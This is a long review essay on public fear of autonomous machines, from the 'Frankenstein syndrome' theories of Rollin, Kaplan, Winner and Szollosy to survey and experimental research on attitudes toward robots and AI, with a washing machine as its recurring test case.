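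A washing machine fits this argument well, since its door lock is the kind of safeguard Asimov had in mind. The comparison is weaker for his own robots. A safety valve simply opens at a set pressure, but a robot obeying the First Law has to recognise a human being, predict what might hurt them and decide what to do, and it could make a mistake at any step. Many of Asimov's plots depend on such mistakes.

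### Rollin's engineered animals

The phrase "Frankenstein syndrome" came to prominence in a debate about the genetic engineering of animals. In 1984, the organisers of a conference on the subject asked the philosopher Bernard Rollin to speak about its moral and social issues. Rollin (1995) recalled in *The Frankenstein Syndrome* that he found nothing on these issues in the university library. When he consulted his colleagues, one said, "You're talking about the Frankenstein thing." Rollin at first thought the remark shallow, but later decided that it expressed what most people think of when they hear of genetic engineering.

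He divided the myth into three parts and gave each a chapter. Rollin (2020), in *Ethical and Societal Issues Occasioned by Xenotransplantation*, an article on transplanting animal organs into people, went over them again:

- **"There are certain things humans were not meant to do."** Rollin thought that this belief was widespread, mainly for religious reasons, but did not raise a genuine ethical issue.
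- **"Rampaging monsters."** These are the dangers of the technology, such as new pathogens. Rollin counted them as ethical issues but thought they were just as much a matter of prudence.
- **"The plight of the creature."** This is the suffering of the engineered animal. For Rollin it was a truly ethical question, because the animal's interests nearly always conflict with human ones.

Rollin thought the first part did damage. He proposed that bad ethics drives out good ethics, just as bad money drives good money out of circulation under Gresham's law in economics. His example was a survey taken after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in which 75% of Americans said that creating her violated God's will. He feared that while people argue about God's will, they pay less attention to safety and to the animals.

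Little of this applies to a washing machine. It cannot suffer, so it has no plight. It can cause damage, such as flooding a kitchen, but that is a matter of prudence. By Rollin's standards, a sensible owner would worry about a washing machine in proportion to its faults, and owners seem to do roughly that.

### Kaplan's taboo on human-like machines

Frédéric Kaplan, a researcher at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, brought the term into robotics. Kaplan (2004), in *Who is Afraid of the Humanoid?*, surveyed Western myths and novels about artificial beings and compared them with aspects of Japanese culture. He called the work a preliminary exploration. Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues, in *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, summarise the argument roughly as follows:

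1. In Western cultures, making and using technology is an important part of how people define themselves.
2. Because so much depends on it, Western cultures surround technology with taboos.
3. One taboo concerns artefacts that merge the human with the machine. Making one is a potential transgression in itself, whatever the artefact goes on to do. This is the Frankenstein syndrome.
4. Japan has no strong taboo of this kind. People there judge the making and use of robots by the same rules as any other conduct.

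Kaplan summarized his view by writing that in the West "technological progress challenges our specificity", meaning the sense of what sets humans apart (quoted in Blair, *Why are humans scared of robots?*). People in the West understand themselves by comparison with machines, so a new machine can both fascinate and frighten them. He wrote that the difference between natural and artificial matters less in Japan.

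Some well-known Japanese figures have drawn the same contrast. Osamu Tezuka, the comics artist who created the robot hero Astro Boy, said that Japanese people show robots "no resistance, simply quiet acceptance", in a passage that CSSIS quotes. Hiroshi Ishiguro, who builds lifelike androids, told an interviewer for Nautilus' *How Human Is Human* that Europeans think "the human is so special". Given their work, neither man is a typical member of the public. Surveys have not always supported their view. In Syrdal and colleagues' study, Japanese respondents were more likely than British ones to volunteer negative feelings.

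Taboos can also be used to explain too much. MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* reports a professor's argument that the West is uneasy about things having spirits, with the Luddites, who smashed automated looms in the 19th century, as an example. But a loom does not look like a person, and the realistic threat to the Luddites' jobs, which the looms were taking, is enough to explain their anger.

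A washing machine doesn't resemble a person, so it breaks no taboo on human-like artefacts, and Kaplan's account correctly implies that people will be calm about it. His point about specificity also implies this, because few people have ever thought that washing clothes made humans special, so they lose none of their identity when a machine does it.

However, the two ideas give different answers for other machines. If Western unease depends on the human form, a motorized shop-window mannequin should disturb people more than a program that writes essays. If it depends on human specificity, the program should disturb them more, because people have long considered writing essays distinctively human.

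People also apply the Frankenstein label to things with no human features. According to *From Mary Shelley to Netflix* (2026), critics in the 1970s compared in-vitro fertilisation to Victor Frankenstein's science, critics of stem-cell research made the same comparison early this century, and opponents of genetically modified crops speak of "Frankenstein food". A taboo that covers both genetically modified crops and humanoid robots would have to be about interfering with nature, especially with living things. It still wouldn't cover washing machines, but it would be much broader than the one Kaplan described.

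### Machines that turn on their makers

A machine could turn on its maker as Shelley's creature does only if it had an aim of its own that conflicted with the maker's and could pursue it against resistance. The creature has a grievance, physical strength and enough intelligence to plan revenge. A washing machine has no aim of its own and no way to resist its owner, so the claim, taken literally, gives people no reason to fear one.

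People often confuse this claim with a more modest one, that inventions can do harm nobody intended. Rollin called his chapter on danger "Rampaging monsters", but its topics include new pathogens, environmental damage and a narrower gene pool, which can all occur without an animal wanting revenge. Household machines can cause accidental harm too.

In *The real reason we're afraid of robots*, the psychologist Iris Berent proposes an explanation for why people imagine betrayal by machines. Berent argues that people intuitively divide the world into objects, which move only when something pushes them, and agents, which have minds and move by themselves. An intelligent machine violates this division because it is plainly an object but behaves as if it were thinking. People resolve the conflict by crediting the machine with a mind, but they find the mixture of mind and matter frightening and mistake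 their own fear for hostility in the machine.

Berent's account may explain the old legend of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and rebels. It explains reactions to household machines less well. Berent names the Roomba as one of the artefacts that violate the division, yet Roomba owners are generally fond of their robots. The account needs some further condition, perhaps a minimum of strength or intelligence, to explain why people would fear a golem but not a Roomba.

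### Makers who abandon their creations

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) read Shelley's novel as a story about the danger of neglect, in which something is made "not in a context of sufficient care". Frankenstein creates a powerful new being, gives no thought to its place among people and tries hard to forget it. The being then makes demands on him, and by the time he accepts responsibility, he can no longer repair the damage.

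Winner thought that whole societies behave like this. He argued that the point of an invention is "to have something and have it over with". People want the result without thinking about how the device works or what it depends on, so technology gives them a "license to forget". They end up relying on huge technical systems they neither understand nor control, and respond passively when these systems rearrange their lives.

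The French sociologist Bruno Latour reached a similar conclusion in *Love Your Monsters*, a 2012 essay on environmental politics. In his reading, Frankenstein did wrong by abandoning the creature, not by making it, and people should care for their technologies as they do their children. Latour (2015) later explained that he had been comparing Frankenstein's flight with the way people on both the left and the right react to ecological problems. He advises staying with a technology and correcting it when it goes wrong, instead of renouncing it in horror.

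Much in Shelley's text supports this reading. The creature says it was "benevolent and good" until misery changed it. But Winner goes a little too far in the creature's defence when he describes its killing of a young boy as unintentional. In the novel, the creature learns that the boy belongs to Frankenstein's family and tells him he will be its first victim.

An essay in The New Atlantis objects that Latour plays down Frankenstein's pride. Frankenstein wanted to create a new species for his own glory, and he thought of the body he was working on as material. The essay argues that this attitude had already made ordinary parental care impossible. Hamilton, in *Love Your Scapegoats*, replies to Latour by rewriting the plot so that Frankenstein is only a nervous assistant and the true creator is his professor, who stays and glories in the monster. This version shows how a maker can stay close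 to an invention and still be too proud of it to admit that it is dangerous.

Winner's "license to forget" fits the washing machine almost perfectly, since its owner loads it, walks away and thinks about something else. Yet the machine does not become a monster, so neglect alone cannot be enough to create one. How much the neglected thing can do also matters. The manufacturer takes more care than the owner by training technicians and fitting safety locks, which is close to the continuing care that Latour recommends.

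Winner was more concerned with large systems than with single devices. A washing machine depends on an electricity grid, a water supply and a chain of factories, all of which its owner can ignore until one fails. On this view, people's calm about washing machines isn't evidence that these systems are under control, because people who have forgotten about a system will be calm whether or not it is safe.

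### Robots as a picture of human fears

Michael Szollosy, who studies literature and film from a psychoanalytic perspective, argued in 2017 that monstrous robots represent what people dislike or fear in themselves. He relied on the idea of projection, in which people attribute a part of themselves they cannot accept, such as their own violence, to somebody or something else. They then see that person or thing as violent and feel persecuted by it.

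In Szollosy's account, people in modern societies fear that science and industry are making them cold and mechanical. They project this coldness, along with older impulses to dominate and destroy, onto imaginary robots and then feel threatened by them. He saw robots as successors to monsters such as Frankenstein's creature, Mr Hyde and Dracula. He pointed out that the play *R.U.R.* appeared soon after the mechanised killing of the First World War, when factories were also treating workers more like machines.

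Projection would explain why science fiction films keep showing two-legged robots with guns, even though these would be a very inefficient way for a superior artificial intelligence to exterminate humanity. Szollosy argued that films keep using them because audiences are really seeing themselves in the robots.

Szollosy also thought that people are probably afraid of fictional robots like the Terminator rather than the robots that already exist or the AI they use every day. A washing machine has no face, limbs or apparent purpose beyond the laundry, so it is hard to project violent fantasies onto it, and his theory implies that people will ignore it. He offered no survey to support the point, however, and one of the alarming newspaper headlines he listed was about a robot vacuum cleaner that "attacks" a South Korean woman's hair. Journalists can make even a real household machine seem threatening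 by describing an accident as an assault.

This reading seems hard to disprove. Projection is unconscious, so people's denials do not count against the theory. Szollosy allowed that people project both cold reason and wild violence, and sometimes good qualities, so a calculating robot, a raging robot and a kind one all fit. He also accepted that other explanations could be true at the same time. Being so hard to disprove is a serious weakness in an explanation of why people are afraid, though it may be no great fault in an interpretation of films and novels, since critics judge interpretations by how much of a work they illuminate.

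Researchers could still derive a version of the theory that is easier to disprove. If people fear robots because they fear becoming mechanical, those who feel their own lives are mechanical should fear robots more than others do, even after allowing for worries about jobs and safety. An experimenter could give half the participants an hour of repetitive, closely timed work, then ask everyone how they feel about a humanoid robot and about an equally dangerous machine with no human shape. If the work made no difference to their feelings about the humanoid, that would count against this version of the theory.

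A positive result would not be enough to show projection, because the participants might simply be reminded of a worry they already knew they had. The researchers would also need to find that people who deny being cold or aggressive see more of those qualities in the robot. Szollosy's theory also suggests that robots should be most frightening when they seem to have no feelings, so it would count against the theory if people were more disturbed by robots that seem to feel.

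The washing machine example can't help us choose between Szollosy and Kaplan, because both lead us to expect calm about a machine that looks nothing like a person. It also can't help us tell whether appearance matters more than ability, because a washing machine has neither a human shape nor a wide range of actions. A fairer test would compare people's reactions to a humanoid robot that can only do laundry and a plain metal box that can do almost anything.

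## How common is fear of autonomous machines, and is it mainly Western?

In surveys, between about a quarter and just over half of people say they fear autonomous robots or artificial intelligence (AI), or worry about losing control to them, depending on the question. The fear does not seem to be mainly Western. Comparisons between Japan and Western countries have given conflicting results, and in a survey of 20 countries, fear of AI was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States. Most of these surveys asked about humanoid robots or AI in general, so they provide little evidence of how people feel when an ordinary appliance acts on its own.

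### Fear of robots and AI in general

Liang and Lee analysed 1,541 people's answers to the Chapman Survey of American Fears, an annual national survey that also covers crime, disasters and unemployment. They concluded that about a quarter of Americans had a heightened fear of autonomous robots and AI. They reached this frequently cited figure by grouping people with similar patterns of answers, not by counting those who chose "very afraid".

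Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, criticised this measure. It had only four items, taken from a broad questionnaire about many fears. One was "Robots that can make their own decisions and take their own actions". The others covered robots replacing workers, AI as a whole, and people trusting AI to do work. The items mix robots with AI, and a general fear with a specific one about jobs, so someone who worried only about unemployment could score fairly high. The quoted item also describes a robot vacuum cleaner quite accurately, but we cannot tell whether any respondent pictured one.

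Kieslich and colleagues also distinguished between fear and the perception of a threat. A person whose loan application goes to an AI system is probably not afraid of the computer, but may see a threat in what it could decide. Their survey of 891 people in Germany covered AI in lending, recruitment and medicine. Respondents found medical AI less threatening overall than AI that screened applicants for loans or jobs. Within medicine, they saw little threat in an AI that detected an illness or recommended a therapy, and more in one that chose the treatment by itself. A survey with only a single question about fear of AI would miss these differences.

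Attitudes towards robots in Europe seem to have become more negative during the 2010s. Kieslich and colleagues cite Gnambs and Appel, who found this change in the European Union's Eurobarometer polls.

More recent surveys about AI probably don't measure fear of robots. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. The most common answer was chatbots (29%), while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. The survey also found that more adults expected AI to affect them negatively than positively, although about half used chatbots.

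In Germany, only about one person in ten had no worries about AI, according to Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,003 people by the country's digital industry association. But even a mild concern counts as a worry. Among the 394 respondents who did not use AI, 44% said they lacked trust in it and only 13% rejected it on principle. Their most common reason for not using it was that they had other ways of doing things, such as searching the internet.

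### Robots in the home

Surveys about home robots give very different figures, partly because their questions differ. YouGov's *Two in five Americans are interested in having a household robot* (2025) reports that 38% of 1,247 US adults wanted a robot to help with household tasks. The consultancy Altman Solon found that 65% of its respondents were interested in owning an "advanced home robot", though only 15% said they were very or extremely familiar with such machines. In Germany, GFU and Oliver Wyman's *Hier Sind die Roboter* (2025), an industry study of about 1,300 people, found that 37% could imagine a robot helping them within five to ten years and 36% could not.

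People can be uninterested in household robots without fearing them. In an earlier Brookings Institution survey of 2,021 American internet users, 68% were not interested in a cleaning robot (Gizmodo, *Most Americans Remain Unwilling to Let a Robot Into Their Home Yet*), but many of them may have been happy with their vacuum cleaners. Answers about discomfort can also be hard to interpret. In Futurism's *Poll Shows Americans Shun Physical Robots But Welcome Smart Home Assistants*, a critic complained that a poll in which 61% felt uncomfortable with robots had not asked respondents what they thought a robot was. The critic expected a question about riding in an autonomous vehicle to produce a different result.

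The worries in the YouGov survey were mostly practical. Cost came first (60%), followed by reliability (49%), privacy (48%), the safety of family members (43%), lack of space (33%) and job losses (21%). Owners of robot vacuum cleaners also complain about reliability. YouGov's published list doesn't include a robot disobeying or taking over, but respondents may have had no chance to mention this if they chose from fixed options, as is usual in such polls.

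People also distinguish between tasks. In YouGov's results, 93% favoured a robot for cleaning floors and 86% for laundry, but only 55% for helping to look after children or elderly people. GFU and Oliver Wyman found that Germans were most critical of robots around children. Both results fit Yang and colleagues' finding that people prefer personal control when a mistake could harm someone.

Fear is more prominent when a survey asks about it directly. In June 2026, Hexagon, a measurement technology company that sells robots, published an international survey. Hexagon said in its release that robots include machines that help at home and "don't always look like people". TechRadar's *Ask people if they want to be cared for by a robot* reports that 46% of British adults said having a robot as a colleague would be frightening, and 28% said exciting. More preferred machine-like robots (27%) than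 human-like ones (14%). However, a colleague is a more personal role than an appliance, so the question may have prompted people to imagine something like a human.

### A survey about both appliances and humanoids

Surveys that ask the same questions about household appliances and humanoid robots are hard to find. The closest is Bitkom's *Smart Home* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,159 people in Germany in June and July 2026. It covered the devices people already used, AI that controls a home, and humanoid robots. The sampling error for the full sample was about 3 percentage points.

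| Response | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|
| Use a robot vacuum cleaner | 33% |
| Would worry about giving up control at home through a humanoid robot | 53% |
| Would find a human-like robot in the home uncanny | 46% |
| Find it frightening to hand control to AI in a smart home | 40% |
| Fear losing control of their home through AI | 38% |

More people worried about control when asked about a humanoid robot than when asked about AI in a smart home. The gap of 13 to 15 points is too large to be due to chance, but the wording may explain some of it. In the full statements, shown on the slides in Rohleder (2026), *Smart Home 2026*, the one about humanoids used *Sorge* (worry), while one of the two about AI used *Angst*, a stronger word for fear. More people will usually admit to a worry than to a fear. But the other statement about AI used a milder verb, and slightly fewer people agreed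 with it than with the *Angst* statement, which suggests that word choice is not the whole explanation.

Even if the gap is real, it cannot be attributed to human shape alone, because a humanoid robot can also do more than a smart home. It can walk around and pick things up, whereas a smart home mostly operates lights, heating and blinds. The survey also did not ask whether a robot vacuum cleaner made anyone worry about control, and it did not cover conventional washing machines.

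Despite this worry, 48% of respondents could imagine using a humanoid at home, while 47% could not, and 57% could imagine talking to one. Almost half would use it only for simple tasks such as cleaning, which is close to what an appliance does. A separate Bitkom release, *Humanoide Haushaltsroboter wären vielen mehrere Tausend Euro wert* (2026), reports that 28% of Germans said they would pay at least €5,000 for a humanoid household robot.

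When the interviewers asked 515 people why they had no smart home devices, the most common reason was fear of hackers (59%), followed by fear that someone would misuse their data (40%). Both fears are about other people misusing a machine or its data.

Simpler household robots have become common in Germany. Bitkom's *Ein Drittel gibt Haushaltsrobotern Namen* (2026) reports that 26 million people have a robot at home that vacuums, cleans windows or mows the lawn. A third name their robots, and many praise or scold them. The American Roomba owners whom Sung and colleagues surveyed were somewhat less likely to name theirs. In the United States, 13% of adults have a robot vacuum cleaner that uses AI, according to Pew Research Center.

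### How the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire works

The Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire (FSQ) is a 30-item survey of hopes and fears about humanoid robots. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire in Britain and Ryukoku University in Japan developed it to investigate Kaplan's idea that Western cultures treat making human-like artefacts as a transgression.

On an older questionnaire, the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale (NARS), people rate 14 statements about robots in general from 1 to 5. One is "I would feel paranoid talking with a robot." The statements form three groups, which cover interacting with robots, the influence of robots on society, and robots with emotions. When Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave the NARS to people in several countries, Japanese respondents were no more positive than Dutch or American ones, and on some measures they were more negative.

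The NARS grew out of answers from Japanese people, however, and Syrdal and colleagues suspected that a good translation might still rely on ideas specific to one culture. They built the FSQ from both cultures instead:

1. They asked people in Britain and Japan open questions about humanoid robots.
2. They sorted the answers into categories, such as specific benefits or harm to relationships between people.
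3. They chose statements to represent the categories from each country.
4. They asked new respondents to rate each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

The statements include "Humanoid robots can make our lives easier", "Humanoid robots may make us even lazier" and "The development of humanoid robots is blasphemous". In one version, the instructions define a humanoid as a robot that looks roughly like a human, with arms, legs and a head, though it may have wheels or a metal skin.

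The FSQ covers only humanoid robots and the people who develop them, apart from one item about robots or AI "making judgments about things". Its results cannot show how people feel about a washing machine, or whether those who dislike humanoids object to their shape or to what they might do.

### Three comparisons of Japan and the West

The research team carried out three surveys, and the results conflict. In the first, 335 people answered open questions. Syrdal and colleagues reported in 2011 that 51.5% of the British respondents expressed no negative feeling about humanoid robots becoming widespread, compared with 29.4% of the Japanese. Almost all of the difference came from worries about people's minds and relationships, such as laziness, unemployment or the meaning of humanity, which 37.8% mentioned in Japan and 13.1% in Britain. Other negative feelings, including worries about physical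 danger, were about equally common in both countries.

These answers count against Kaplan, but another question in the same survey partly supports him. Of the British answers about what humanoids should not do, 70.8% named tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as caring and making decisions. Only 40.8% of the Japanese answers did, and the rest were mostly about activities such as crime and war. Syrdal and colleagues thought the Japanese respondents were applying society's ordinary rules to robots, much as Kaplan had suggested. However, the categories for this question were the least reliable in the survey. Two people who sorted the same answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

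The second comparison was the first to use the FSQ across cultures. Syrdal, Nomura and Dautenhahn, in *The Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire*, compared 146 Westerners with a similar number of Japanese people, whom they drew from a sample of 1,000 to match the Westerners in age and gender. They grouped the items into five scales:

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Western average | Japanese average |
|---|---|---|
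| General negative attitudes | 4.23 | 4.31 |
| General positive attitudes | 4.97 | 4.29 |
| Objections of principle | 2.55 | 3.06 |
| Trust in the robots' creators | 4.56 | 3.88 |
| Fears about human relationships | 4.01 | 4.01 |

The scale for objections of principle comes closest to Kaplan's taboo, since it includes the items about blasphemy. The Japanese scored higher on it, the opposite of what his theory implies. Both averages were well below 4, the midpoint, so on the whole neither group thought that making humanoids was wrong in itself.

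Syrdal and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the results could support Kaplan, because positive and negative attitudes were more closely related among Westerners than among the Japanese. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation among Westerners was −0.39, so people who expected more good from humanoids tended to have fewer complaints. Among the Japanese it was 0.01, which is practically no relationship. Syrdal and colleagues inferred that Westerners were responding to humanoid robots as such, while the Japanese were judging each issue separately.

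In early 2014, for the third survey, Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn's *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK* used a survey company to recruit 100 people in each country, half in their twenties and half in their fifties. This time the British had more negative feelings about humanoids than the Japanese, and nationality accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Kaplan's theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the two countries did not differ in "root anxiety", a measure of religious and philosophical objections that again included blasphemy. The average score was 9.9 on a scale from 3 to 21.

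| Year of report or survey | People | Who was more negative overall | Objections of principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 130 in Britain, 205 in Japan | Japanese | Not measured, but the British more often wanted to keep human-like tasks from robots |
| 2013 | 146 Westerners and a matched Japanese group | Japanese, slightly | Higher among the Japanese |
| 2014 | 100 in each country | British | No difference |

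Nomura and colleagues also asked people whether they had any commitment to religion, and found no correlation between religious commitment and root anxiety. This is surprising because the scale mentions blasphemy. Some respondents may have taken the word loosely, to mean that something felt deeply wrong. The survey had only one question about religion, though, so it could easily have missed a connection.

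### Why the results conflict

Sampling is one likely reason. In the 2011 survey, most Japanese respondents were students who filled in the form after a lecture. The British respondents had taken part in robot experiments or knew someone who had, so they may have been unusually interested in robots. The 2013 study recruited Westerners through social media and a university's internal website, and it counted speakers of European and Middle Eastern languages on several continents as "Western". The 2014 samples were better matched but small, and they included no one in their thirties or forties.

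Another problem is that the FSQ's scales have changed from study to study. Researchers form the scales by factor analysis, a method that finds groups of items whose scores tend to rise and fall together. It produced five groups in 2013 and four in 2014, of which Nomura and colleagues kept three. An average for "negative feelings" in one study therefore covers different items from the average in another. HRI Scale Database's *Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire (FSQ)*, an independent review, gives the 2013 version 77% for meeting 10 of 13 guidelines. It failed one because its developers did not test whether it measures what it is supposed to. The 2014 survey partly addressed this by finding that people with high scores for negative feelings on the FSQ also tended to score high on the NARS.

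People in different places can also interpret the same questionnaire item differently. In the 2013 study, Japanese people who agreed that humanoids "may make us even lazier" tended to view the robots more positively, while Westerners who agreed tended to view them less positively. Perhaps some Japanese respondents saw laziness as a side effect of a useful machine. Syrdal and colleagues dropped the item from their scale, but in 2014 it was one of the clearest signs of negative feelings.

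The item closest to describing a takeover, "in the future, society will be dominated by humanoid robots", was just as unstable. In 2013 it grouped with the objections of principle. In 2014 it was linked to negative feelings, positive expectations and root anxiety, so it did not fit on any one scale. The item measures what people expect to happen, and someone could agree with it without being afraid.

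The stronger correlations among the Western answers are also weak evidence for a taboo. People who like everything about humanoids would produce the same consistency as people who dislike everything about them, and the Western group was fairly positive on average. The Japanese answers were also less spread out on all five scales, which tends to weaken correlations. A habit of agreeing with statements whatever their content could have had a similar effect, because agreeing with both favourable and unfavourable items makes the two seem less opposed.

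The 2014 results give a further reason for doubt. If Westerners have one underlying attitude to humanoids, the correlation between negative feelings and positive expectations should again be clearly negative in Britain and close to zero in Japan. Nomura and colleagues found this instead:

| Group of 50 people | Correlation between negative feelings and positive expectations |
|---|---|
| British, in their fifties | −0.40 |
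| British, in their twenties | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Japanese, in their fifties | −0.23 (not significant) |
| Japanese, in their twenties | 0.38 |

Only the older British group matched the earlier Western pattern. But the Westerners in the 2013 study were 28 on average, so the younger British group should have been the better match. Among young Japanese people, those who expected more from humanoids also had more negative feelings about them. The groups are small and the scales differ slightly, but the supposedly Western pattern seems to depend at least partly on age or on who happened to take part.

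### Fear of AI in 20 countries

Two countries are too few to show whether a fear is Western. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each country, with samples representative in age and gender. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist.

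Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. A taboo peculiar to Western culture cannot explain the high scores in India and Saudi Arabia, although the low scores in Japan and China fit the popular contrast between East and West. Dong and colleagues also cite earlier research in which 47% of North Americans worried about harmful AI, compared with 25% of Southeast Asians and 11% of East Asians. Together, these results are better evidence that East Asians are unusually relaxed about AI than that Westerners are unusually afraid of it.

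To test whether the differences between countries were due to chance, Dong and colleagues built 20 imaginary countries by drawing people at random from the whole sample. The average fear of AI in each job varied far more between the real countries than between the imaginary ones. This rules out chance, but people in some countries may still choose high numbers on a scale more readily, whatever the question.

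Dong and colleagues proposed that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the qualities the job needs. Respondents rated how much each job requires eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and intelligence, and how much of each trait AI could ever have. For each person and job, the researchers counted the traits for which AI's potential met or exceeded the requirement. If someone thought a judge needed to score 90 for fairness and AI could reach only 70, fairness was not counted.

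Each additional requirement that people thought AI could meet went with a drop in fear of about one point out of 100, so someone who thought it could meet all eight would be only about eight points less afraid than someone who thought it could meet none. The number of requirements met explained just 0.4% of the variation between individual answers, but about 40% of the variation between the average scores for each job in each country, where individual differences largely cancel out. The relationship did not appear in China, Japan or Turkey, the three least fearful countries.

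National wealth, religiosity and individualism did not correlate significantly with fear of AI in any of the six jobs, though with only 20 countries the researchers could have detected only fairly strong relationships. People in very different cultures largely agreed about which jobs were the most worrying to give to AI. An AI judge was the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, and an AI journalist was among the two least feared in 17.

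The survey did not include laundry or vacuuming. If the explanation is right, people should have little fear of machines that do these chores, because few would say the work requires warmth, fairness or imagination.

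## Is it autonomy itself that frightens people?

People become somewhat warier of robots and AI in general after they see or read about an autonomous machine, but in the largest set of experiments this effect was small. The machines in these experiments could also ignore a command or switch goals, which no washing machine does, so the results don't show that people fear the kind of autonomy an appliance has.

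A survey about humanoid robots cannot separate people's reactions to the robots' autonomy from their reactions to the robots' shape, strength or fame. Researchers can separate these in an experiment by randomly giving each person one of two descriptions of the same machine. If the two groups then give clearly different answers, the description is the likely cause.

### Robots that can disregard commands

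Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed people in the United States a video of robots doing various tasks. The researchers told some of them that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and told the others that the robots could only follow commands. They then measured two kinds of perceived threat:

- **Realistic threat** is a perceived danger to jobs, safety or resources. A warehouse worker who expects a robot to replace them sees a realistic threat.
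- **Identity threat** is a perceived danger to what makes humans distinct. Someone who thinks that only people can comfort a child may see an identity threat in a robot that does it well.

People who saw the supposedly autonomous robots rated robots in general as more threatening in both ways. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

Złotowski and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Both kinds of threat helped to explain why the autonomous robots made attitudes worse, but realistic threat often explained more. This fits poorly with Kaplan's account, which traces Western unease to human specificity and so to identity threat. The participants seem to have cared at least as much about jobs and safety. The mediation result is less secure than the main one, because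 the study randomly assigned the descriptions people received but could not assign how threatened they felt. People who already disliked robots may have reported more threat as a result.

### An assistant that changes its own goals

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 2,702 American adults. They wanted to separate autonomy from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel, because stories about AI usually combine the two. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and searches for information.

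The first experiment, with 254 people, varied only autonomy. In one version, Corion could never turn itself on. When a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room, it stayed off until someone turned it on for a new calculation. In the other version, Corion could turn itself on at any time. When the breeze came, it did so, then gave up its calculations to read about wind and heat. Everyone then read about a bad day at work, when Corion was blamed for a mistake and had to do overtime.

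Pauketat and colleagues report the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers typically vary:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

On average, the first group rated Corion's autonomy 11.6 out of 100 and the second rated it 74.7. The standard deviation was about 20, so the difference of 63.1 points gives a *d* of roughly 3.2. Ratings of how harmful AI is differed by only about half a point on a seven-point scale, a *d* of 0.28.

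In other words, if we pick one person at random from each group and the answers follow a bell curve, the person who read about the autonomous Corion will rate its autonomy higher than the other person does about 99% of the time. But that person will rate AI as more harmful only about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

| What people rated | Effect of describing Corion as autonomous (*d*) |
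|---|---|
| Corion's autonomy | 3.20 |
| Corion's mind, including thoughts and feelings | 1.47 |
| Corion's sentience | 1.30 |
| Whether robots and AIs deserve respectful treatment | 0.44 |
| Whether fairness applies to robots and AIs | 0.33 |
| Whether robots and AIs are harmful | 0.28 |
| Support for bans on advanced AI | 0.12 (not significant) |

People who read about the autonomous Corion became a little more worried about AI and a little more sympathetic to it. The effect on moral concern for AI was slightly larger than the effect on perceived harm. Fear of autonomy alone would not explain the increase in sympathy.

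The questions about harm and bans may also have been too general to reveal much fear of Corion. They covered robots and AI as a whole, including possible harm to future generations, and one of the questions about bans concerned "AI-enhanced humans", which have little to do with an assistant like Corion. Reading about one imaginary example is unlikely to change people's opinion of a whole technology much. Złotowski and colleagues did find more opposition to robotics research, but their robots could disregard people, and participants had watched them at work.

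The second experiment described Corion as sentient or not, and the last two combined both descriptions. In the last two, Pauketat and colleagues reported the effects on harm in a different form, which converts to the approximate values of *d* shown here:

| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | Not tested |
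| 2 | 256 | Not tested | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | about 0.24 | Not significant |
| 4 | 1,451 | about 0.11 | Not significant |

Autonomy increased perceived harm in all three experiments that tested it, but the effect was smallest in the largest experiment, where it was barely significant (*p* = 0.043). Sentience increased perceived harm only when the description did not mention autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people in the second experiment assumed a sentient machine would also be autonomous, and participants did rate such a machine as much more autonomous (*d* = 1.64).

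When Pauketat and colleagues pooled all four experiments, sentience had a larger average effect than autonomy (0.90 against 0.70), but autonomy had the more consistent effect on perceived harm. The averages cover all seven measures in the first table, and the largest values come from questions about Corion's own mind, such as whether it could feel, asked of people who had just read that it was sentient. The higher average for sentience therefore doesn't show that people find a sentient machine more frightening.

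### A home robot that suggests music

Corion worked in an office, and Złotowski and colleagues asked about robots in general. *Robocalypse?* (Stapels and Eyssel, 2021) came closer to the household by asking 163 German university students to imagine living with VIVA, a robot as tall as a primary school child, with animated eyes and a mouth.

In the less autonomous version, a person comes home, calls the robot VIVA by name and orders it to play music. In the more autonomous version, VIVA notices the person nod, welcomes them home and suggests music, which it plays once they agree. In this version, it also moves around the home independently and decides when to recharge.

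Stapels and Eyssel expected autonomy to make people more ambivalent, which means having strong positive and negative views of the same thing. They measured this in two ways. The first was to have students list their positive and negative thoughts about living with VIVA, and to calculate a score from the number of each:

ambivalence = (*P* + *N*) ÷ 2 − |*P* − *N*|

Here *P* is the number of positive thoughts and *N* the number of negative ones. A student with three of each scores 3 − 0 = 3, while a student with six positive thoughts and no negative ones scores 3 − 6 = −3. For the second measure, students rated how conflicted they felt on a scale from 1 to 7.

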